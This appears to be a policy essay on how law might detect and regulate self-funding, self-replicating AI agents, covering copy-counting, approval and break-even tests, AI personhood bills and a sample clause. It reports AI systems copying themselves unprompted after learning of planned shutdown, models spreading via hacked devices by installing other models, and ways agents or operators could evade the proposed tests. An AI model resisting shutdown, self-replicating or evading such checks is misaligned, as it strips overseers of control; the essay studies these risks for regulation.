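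### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed their rules

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed their rules on replication while models were getting much better at it.

The claim about OpenAI is mostly right. Its 2025 framework made replication a "research category". Unlike "tracked categories" such as cybersecurity, research categories have no thresholds at which a model needs safeguards before release. OpenAI says this is because its account of how replication could cause severe harm isn't mature enough, but it plans to turn replication into a tracked category.

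The blogger thezvi rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and thinks that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. The category may change again, because OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework.

The claim about Anthropic is plausible but harder to confirm. Live in the Future says that Anthropic treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards in 2023, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in late 2024, and dropped it from its thresholds in version 3.0 of its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the first version tied safeguards to defined capability levels and that Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two recently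 updated thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. That fits the claim, but an unchanged replication threshold wouldn't appear in a list of updates. Anthropic has also revised the policy four times since version 3.0, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as current.

### What counts as a copy

Until now, each separately running instance of an agent has counted as one copy. Other reasonable definitions give very different totals.

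Suppose Agent A's program runs as three processes on one server, each working for a different client and all using the same commercial model. On a second server, the engineer runs the same program and instructions as one process with a downloaded model. Over a day, the four processes open 25 sessions, or separate conversations with a model.

| What counts as a copy | Agent A's total |
|---|---|
| A running process | 4 |
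| A session | 25 in a day |
| A set of weights on the agent's own servers | 1 |
| A process with the original instructions and the original model | 3 |

Counting processes, though a natural choice, can give too low a number. A programmer could rewrite Agent A's four processes as one that switches between jobs, and the count would fall to one although Agent A would do the same work. Counting sessions would give too high a number, because every chat with a commercial assistant would be a copy.

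Counting weights makes sense if the worry is that a model could keep running after its provider is gone. It is also practical for a developer before release. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* asks companies to keep an internal registry of every device and location where they store an unreleased model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, though, nobody has a complete list of where they are. Under this method, an unused backup also counts as a copy, while a fleet of a thousand agents that buy inference from a provider counts as zero copies.

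The hardest case to classify as a copy is a different model given the same instructions. In Palisade Research's hacking experiments, Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead and, as Live in the Future reports, gave it the task of spreading further. Under a definition based on weights, Claude never copied itself. The IDAIS wording would cover the new system only if Qwen were about as capable as Claude. For a regulator trying to stop a fleet, whether the task is the same matters more than whether the weights are the same, because the new system continues the old one's work.

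Looking for weights that pass from parent to child could also miss copies, because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, a replicator could download its weights again from a public site each time it reached a new device.

### How Pan and colleagues defined success

Pan and colleagues needed a definition precise enough to score experiments. They counted an AI system as replicating itself if it autonomously created a running, separate copy with the same functionality on a device it could access. "Separate" means that the copy doesn't need the original to keep running. They mainly tested downloadable models for this reason. If a system used GPT-o1 through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could stop both the original and the copy by shutting down the model.

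A system had to reach four milestones: getting into the target device, transferring its code and weights, starting the model there, and starting the scaffolding so that the copy could accept requests. An attempt succeeded if the model and the scaffolding were both running on the target device and responded to queries. The researchers told each system to replicate but didn't tell it how, and gave it ten attempts without help.

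Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

This definition works well in a laboratory, where the researchers know which system is the original and which device to check. An inspector who found a similar program on a rented server might not know either of these things. The scoring is also looser than the definition, because a copy that answers a query may not be able to do everything the original can. A law that required the same functionality would need a way to test it, and an operator might escape the law by making each copy slightly worse.

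The ordinary trials would probably not have triggered a copy-counting, approval or break-even test, because each successful attempt produced one extra copy at a researcher's request and the system earned nothing. But Pan and colleagues also built a scenario in which a system learned, while doing unrelated work, that people intended to shut it down. They report cases in which it copied itself without being told to. An approval test would apply to the first such copy, but the other two tests probably would not, because there would be only two copies and no income.

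### Rules, standards and the compute threshold

Lawmakers can write a rule that settles in advance what the law requires, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a standard that inspectors and courts interpret afterward, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they suit common behavior, while standards suit behavior that is rare or takes many forms.

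If a detailed break-even rule cost $2 million more to write than a standard but saved $5,000 each time someone applied it, it would pay for itself after 400 cases. No agent has yet been shown to cover all its own costs, so a standard such as "able to keep running without a sponsor" might be cheaper for now. But copying happens all the time on commercial services, so a law that required a court to judge each new copy would be unworkable.

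A copy-counting test is a rule once the law has defined a copy. Break-even is less of a rule than it looks, because applying terms such as "market price" and "common control" takes a good deal of judgment. An approval test can be either a standard, such as "adequate human control", or a rule, such as "a signed record for each copy".

Experts can disagree even about a threshold that a company has set in advance. METR, which evaluates AI models, used extensive non-public data from Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

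The AI Act avoids much of this by using a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. This count is only a proxy for risk, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two engineers with the same records should get similar answers.

However, the proxy is becoming outdated. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They suggest updating the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or considering other measures, such as a model's capabilities.

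As inference gets cheaper, break-even and copy counts would both apply to more harmless cases, because more harmless agents will pay for themselves and more ordinary companies will run thousands of copies. Break-even also lacks the compute threshold's main advantage, predictability, because a developer can't know in advance whether an agent will find customers. Approval doesn't depend on prices, but people who receive hundreds of requests may start to approve them without checking.

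### How the tests compare

Two inspectors would probably agree on whether copying was approved if the law required a signed record. They might disagree if the permission was vague, for example if the engineer told Agent A to do whatever it took to finish its jobs faster and it made nine copies.

Inspectors who count copies can disagree widely, as Agent A's totals show, but this matters only near the limit. A firm running 10,000 processes is far above a limit of 1,000 whether inspectors count processes or sessions. Inspectors' results are least consistent under break-even. From the same 30 days of Agent A's records, one inspector could calculate a gain of $710 and another a loss of $680, depending on which receipts they count and how they price inference.

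It can also be easier to establish whether a copy was approved than whether an agent breaks even or how many copies exist. A break-even test usually needs records from at least two companies, and a hosting company can count only the copies on its own servers. An approval law can require the operator to produce a record of approval and treat any copy without one as unapproved. IDAIS proposes a similar burden of proof for developers, who would have to show that their systems won't cross the red lines. But an approval law's record requirement works only if the regulator can find the operator, and it does little to help detect a copy nobody knows about.

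An operator could manipulate all three tests by adjusting the accounts, merging processes to reduce the count, or having a script approve every request. An agent with money could also hire a stranger to approve its copies. An approval law would therefore have to specify whose approval is valid and how many copies one approval can cover, so it would share some of the difficulty of counting copies.

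An approval test can give the earliest warning of replication. In the earlier invented case, an agent makes a $4 surplus each day and a copy costs $120, so it can afford its first copy after 30 days. An approval test could apply at that moment. A break-even test based on 90 days of accounts would apply when there were between 10 and 20 copies, and a limit of 1,000 copies would take about seven months to reach. A break-even test with a period shorter than 30 days could apply before the first copy, but the result would depend heavily on luck if the agent's income were uneven. Lowering the limit to ten copies would also give an earlier warning, but it would cover a great many businesses that use agents.

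Agents that spread by hacking could multiply much faster. Live in the Future reports that Palisade's simulator produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Palisade presents as a theoretical upper bound, not a forecast. At anything close to that speed, the number of copies could pass 1,000 on the first day, so 90 days of accounts would come too late to be useful.

None of the tests tracks danger closely. Ten thousand copies that depend on one company's servers may be easier to stop than ten copies on ten computers whose owners don't know about them. It might be more useful to count the companies or owners who would all have to act to shut down every copy. That could be one for copies run by a customer-service company and thousands for a replicator on household devices.

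Approval is more closely related to human control, but it doesn't identify dangerous copies that somebody wanted. Except for fleets that live on savings, break-even shows roughly whether a fleet could survive without a sponsor's money.

### Five cases

The table assumes a limit of 1,000 running copies and a 90-day break-even test based on the prices an agent would pay without its sponsor. Under the approval test, a responsible person must approve each copy or a stated number of copies, and can approve only copies on machines they have a right to use.

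| Case | More than 1,000 copies? | Unapproved copies? | Breaks even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's 10,000 customer-service copies, sold at a profit | Yes | No | Yes |
| One profitable trading agent | No | No | Yes |
| A loss-making fleet of 33 copies living on seed money | No | Yes, unless its creator approved that many | No |
| A patron's fleet of 2,000 copies | Yes | No | No |
| A replicator on hijacked devices | Yes, eventually | Yes, from the first copy | Depends on the price of stolen computing |

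The approval test has its clearest advantage in the case of hijacked devices, provided the law requires the owners' permission. The person who launched the replicator may have told it to spread, and a carelessly written law might count that as approval. If the number of copies doubles every three days, the first unapproved copy appears on about day 3 and the total passes 1,000 on day 30. In practice, it could take much longer for anyone to notice an unapproved copy. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware, so no single manufacturer would necessarily see all the hijacked devices.

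An approval test also works best for the fleet that runs on seed money, a case that resembles the first EternalSeedBox run. Someone wrote the program and started the first server, but that isn't the same as approving 32 more. A break-even test would never catch the fleet, and a copy count would catch it only with a limit of 32 or less.

The patron's fleet is the best case for counting. The patron approves every copy and pays every bill, so neither of the other tests applies. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Palisade gives for suitable hardware, 2,000 copies would cost $48,000 to $96,000 a day, and a hosting company would have a record of a customer that large. But the count can't distinguish this fleet from the customer-service firm's, which has five times as many copies and is probably much less dangerous. A regulator would have to find out what the copies were doing before acting against them.

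For the customer-service firm, approval gives the most sensible result. One decision by a manager can cover all 10,000 copies, and the firm can still switch them off. Both of the other tests include the copies, the copy count because there are so many and break-even because they make money. If the firm used the same copies only to answer its own customers for free, they would no longer break even because they would have no revenue, but they would be no safer.

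Of the three tests, only break-even applies to the trading agent, and there is usually little reason for it to apply while the owner holds the keys to the agent's wallet. It becomes useful if the owner disappears, because the agent can then keep running with nobody in charge. The other two tests still don't apply, since the agent has made no copies to count or approve. Break-even has a clear advantage only for an agent like this one, and only if a regulator can get hold of its accounts before it starts making copies.

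## Writing the test into a rule

A break-even rule has to place its duties on people or companies, because the law doesn't treat AI systems as persons. Agent A can't own its $1,400, sign a contract in its own name or owe a fine. When software causes harm, courts look for a human or a company. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case where a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

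### Who owns an agent's money

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by banning AI systems from owning property and voiding any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*). It probably won't pass soon. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. A year later, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline. Bills that haven't passed when the two-year session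 ends have to start again.

The property ban alone would change little, since something that isn't a person already can't own property. The next sentence of the bill matters more to a drafter, because it assigns an agent's assets to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Agent A's wallet would legally belong to the engineer, and a court could order the engineer to hand over the keys. But if one programmer wrote an agent, a second launched it and a third maintains it, the bill leaves open which of them owns the money.

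The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", quoted in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill would therefore void any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable. This could rule out a useful remedy when nobody can find the human. Law professor Shawn Bayern argues in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a victim should be able to sue ownerless software directly if a court could enforce the judgment, for example by getting into the computer that runs the software and seizing its wallet keys.

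Qu and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the law would attach duties to the agent's funds. The authorities could freeze or seize those funds, and people who materially enable or benefit from the agent's deployment would remain liable. Qu and colleagues also consider a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's, under which a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance.

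They warn, however, that full personhood could shield people from liability. Someone could launch an agent to commit fraud, take the proceeds, and leave the agent as the only defendant, with no money. House Bill 469 addresses the corporate version of this problem. It would let a victim pursue a parent company that had deliberately left its AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.

### Companies with no human members

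An agent might get around a property ban by controlling a company, because a company can own property. Bayern argued in 2014 that American law may already allow this. The model statute for limited liability companies (LLCs), which several states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But this rule isn't on the statute's list of rules that an LLC's founding agreement can't override. A founder could write an agreement that waives the rule and puts software in charge, and then withdraw.

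LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts this reading and cites Matthew Scherer's argument that an LLC without members can last only briefly. But LoPucki accepts another of Bayern's methods. The founder creates two LLCs whose agreements both give control to software, makes each LLC the only member of the other, and leaves. Each company still has a member, so the 90 days never begin. Some critics expect courts to find a way to block such arrangements. Bayern disputes this in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

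LoPucki considers these companies dangerous because they give software an identity under which it can trade while hiding that no human is in control. LoPucki expects such software to do best in crime, because it is hard to catch and impossible to punish, and points out that profits could make it "self-sufficient". Judging by the trials in real shops, the article was too optimistic about how soon software could run a profitable business, but the argument about punishment doesn't depend on the timing.

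One state couldn't solve the problem by changing its company law. An LLC can do business in other states while its home state's law governs its internal affairs, so a single permissive state would be enough to let agents avoid stricter company law elsewhere. LoPucki adds that governments compete to sell company charters, which gives them a reason to be permissive. A break-even rule should therefore apply to any agent that sells services or rents servers in the state, wherever its company was formed.

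Requiring a human member wouldn't be enough either, so the rule must also require someone who can stop the agent in practice. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously.

### Who should bear the duty

The operator is the best first choice to hold responsible, because the operator can usually read the accounts and switch the agent off. But an operator can abandon the agent. House Bill 469 defines an AI system's "owner" to include anyone who creates or deploys it, and a break-even rule could similarly keep the person who launched an agent responsible until somebody else takes over. Bayern thinks a designer who launched an unreasonably dangerous system could already be liable for negligence, and that forming an LLC wouldn't remove that liability.

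The developer of the underlying model is less suitable. It can test a model before release and cut off a customer's access, but thousands of customers may build agents on the same model, and the developer doesn't see their sales. The Ohio bill similarly makes the owner or user responsible for harm and the developer liable for defects.

A hosting company can turn off servers, and a payment firm can block payments. But if the law punished them for failing to notice a self-funding agent, they would probably turn away any customer that looked like one. It would be fairer to require them to act on the regulator's orders but not to search for such agents.

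The rule could also impose a duty on anyone who takes a share of the profits. Under Qu and colleagues' proposal, a developer who collects a levy from every copy's wallet would be liable as a beneficiary, even if the agent launched the copies itself. If the wallets are independent, there may be no beneficiary, and the regulator would have to find whoever enabled the launch.

### Ban or registration

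A law could forbid building an agent that is intended to fund itself. Inspectors could then act before the agent earned anything. But they would have to prove the builder's intent, and the code that collects a fee and pays for a server looks much the same in an ordinary billing program. The law would also miss an agent that started breaking even by accident.

A ban on running self-funding agents avoids the question of intent, but it gives operators a reason to waste money. With the cheaper model, Agent A has a surplus of $425 over 30 days, so the engineer could comply by having it spend $430 on useless advertisements.

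More seriously, a business has to cover its costs to last, so this ban would let agents run a business only while it was losing money. Bayern gives the example of software that effectively owns a network of vending machines, though not legally. It orders the stock, pays people to fill the machines, and can charge less than its rivals because no owner expects a profit. People already buy from organizations without profit-seeking owners, such as cooperative grocery stores and nonprofit hospitals. A group of customers might pay to launch the software to get the cheaper service.

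LoPucki's worry about crime applies to the same kind of business. The two arguments are compatible, because software without an owner could profit from selling cheap snacks or from laundering money, and the profit alone wouldn't show which. It makes more sense to require that someone be responsible for the software than to bar it from making a profit.

Registration could achieve this. Bayern proposes that the state recognize a software-run company if it pays an annual fee, accepts legal papers electronically and satisfies any court judgments against it. A break-even rule could also require a named human. Criminals wouldn't register, but the authorities could then act against them for failing to register, before proving any other crime.

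The fee would have to be small. An average iLands agent costs about $84 a year to run, so a $50 fee would raise its costs by 60%. A platform could instead register all its agents at once and name one person for them.

### How much weight break-even should carry

If break-even is a conclusive trigger, the duty applies as soon as the accounts show break-even, whatever else is true of the agent. This is acceptable for a light duty, such as filling in a form, but not for a shutdown, because some agents will break even by luck. If 1,000 people ran the losing trading program from the earlier example for a year, adding money whenever it ran low, about 170 of the programs would show a profit.

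Break-even could instead create a rebuttable presumption that nobody controls the agent. The owner of a trading program could rebut it in a few minutes by switching the program off and on again. If an agent had no owner, nobody would come forward and the presumption would stand. This puts the burden of proof on the person most likely to have the evidence, although an owner who is away for a long time might miss the notice.

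A court could treat break-even as one of several factors in deciding how independent an agent was, along with its savings, who held its keys and how it had behaved. The court could then deal sensibly with an agent that had never earned anything but had enough seed money to run for eight years. Its decisions would be hard to predict, however, so this approach suits rare and serious decisions better than routine ones.

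### The combined test

A drafter could reserve serious remedies for self-funding agents that can also start new copies of themselves and that no person is both able and obliged to stop.

| Condition | What it excludes | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Self-funding | Agents that need a sponsor or live on savings | Which receipts and prices count |
| Able to start new copies | A trading program confined to one server | Whether ability means skill, money or permission |
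| No person able and obliged to stop it | A firm's 10,000 customer-service copies | How much power the person needs, and how quickly they must act |

The copying condition moves the threshold from Level 2 of Qu and colleagues' scheme to roughly Level 3. Waiting until an agent has copied itself would make the condition easy to prove but give up the early warning. Testing the agent's skill at copying itself would preserve the warning but require experts, and many capable models might pass. A reasonable compromise is to check whether the agent has the money and passwords to rent a server and start a copy without anyone's approval. An operator could then exempt an agent by having the hosting company ask for confirmation before each new rental.

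The third condition needs both "able" and "obliged". The owner of EternalSeedBox, the self-copying file-sharing program, can stop the whole fleet with a software update but may have no duty to do so. A company director might have that duty but lack the password needed to carry it out. An inspector could check ability with a drill that requires the named person to stop every copy within 24 hours. Stopping every copy would interrupt an honest business, so a regulator might accept a drill on a few copies and inspect the controls for the rest.

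Each extra condition also gives the inspector another chance to make a mistake. If an inspector judged each condition correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the inspector would correctly identify only 73% of the agents that met all three.

The combined test would still exclude a fleet funded by savings and perhaps a replicator on hijacked devices. Dropping the self-funding condition would bring in both. When the other two conditions are met, self-funding probably matters mainly because it makes the case more urgent. An agent that nobody can shut down will still stop soon if it has no income and only enough money for five days, while one that covers its costs may keep running.

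### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration, not a quotation from any law or bill. It uses break-even alone for registration and the combined test for anything more drastic.

> 1. If an agent has covered its own costs over the latest 90 days, its operator must register it within 14 days and name a responsible person.
> 2. The responsible person must be able to stop the agent, its copies and its spending within 24 hours without anyone else's help, and must do so if the regulator orders it.
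> 3. The operator is whoever runs the agent or, if nobody does, whoever launched it.
> 4. If an agent has run for 90 days and nobody shows who pays for it, the regulator must presume that it has covered its own costs.
> 5. A court may freeze an agent's funds and order its shutdown if the agent has covered its own costs, can start copies of itself without a person's approval, and has no responsible person.
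> 6. Hosting companies, model providers and payment firms must carry out these orders but do not have to search for agents.
> 7. Registration does not reduce anyone's liability for harm.
> 8. These rules expire after five years unless the legislature renews them.

A schedule would define revenue to exclude money from the operator, and would calculate costs at the prices the agent would pay without the operator's help.

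The rule has an expiry date in response to The Regulatory Review's criticism of the state personhood laws, which have none. A break-even rule needs an expiry date more than most laws do, because falling inference prices would bring more harmless agents under the rule every year.

Suppose Agent A's $1,400 ledger is the same for three 30-day periods in a row. Under the schedule, the agent lost $250 in each period, so the engineer doesn't have to register it.

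If Agent A switches to the cheaper model and earns the $425 surplus in each of the next three periods, the engineer has 14 days to register it. The engineer can name themselves in the registration, since the server is on their card and the Upwork account is in their name. They also need a key to the wallet. If only Agent A has one, the engineer can stop the program but not necessarily a payment it has already scheduled or a copy that has the same key. Once the engineer has a key and can shut down any copies, Agent A can keep its customers and its surplus.

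Suppose the engineer cancels the card after Agent A has moved to a server that it pays for from its wallet. The engineer is still the operator under the third rule, because they launched Agent A. But if they no longer have the passwords, Agent A has no responsible person under the second rule. If it can also rent another server by itself, a court can order its shutdown.

### From notice to shutdown

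The remedies should become harsher only as milder ones fail or the evidence gets stronger.

| Stage | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The regulator suspects that an agent covers its costs | The operator has 14 days to answer, and providers preserve their records |
| Registration | The accounts or the presumption confirm it | The operator names a responsible person or pays a fine |
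| Stop on copying | Nobody suitable comes forward, and the agent can copy itself | Hosting companies refuse it new servers |
| Freezing of funds | A court finds that the agent meets the combined test | Payment firms and stablecoin issuers block its money |
| Shutdown | The court finds that freezing isn't enough | Hosts stop every copy, and model providers cancel its keys |

The sample clause would need another line to authorize the stop on copying. This stage is worth having because it prevents growth without cutting off existing customers, and a mistake here does limited damage. If 1% of the copies then failed each day and the lineage couldn't replace them, the number of copies would halve in about 69 days.

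How quickly a freeze stops an agent depends on what the agent holds. With the cheaper model, Agent A uses $22.50 of inference a day, so $100 of prepaid credit would last about four days. But with $1,000 in bitcoin that nobody could freeze, it could pay all its bills for about 36 days without earning anything. A court that expected this could order the freeze and the shutdown together.

Giving notice before freezing funds is fair to a person, but an agent that reads its own mail could move its money within minutes. If there is no known operator, the court should be able to freeze the funds before anyone gives notice, and then hold a hearing within a few days. The shutdown order should reach all known hosts at the same time, because copies on one server might otherwise move to another. Hosts should keep the agent's files as evidence and so that a wrongly accused operator can restart the agent.

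The frozen money should go first to customers who paid for unfinished work and to people the agent harmed. Under the Ohio bill's rule, anything left would belong to the person responsible for the agent. To claim it, the person who launched the agent and disappeared would have to come forward and accept responsibility for what it had done.
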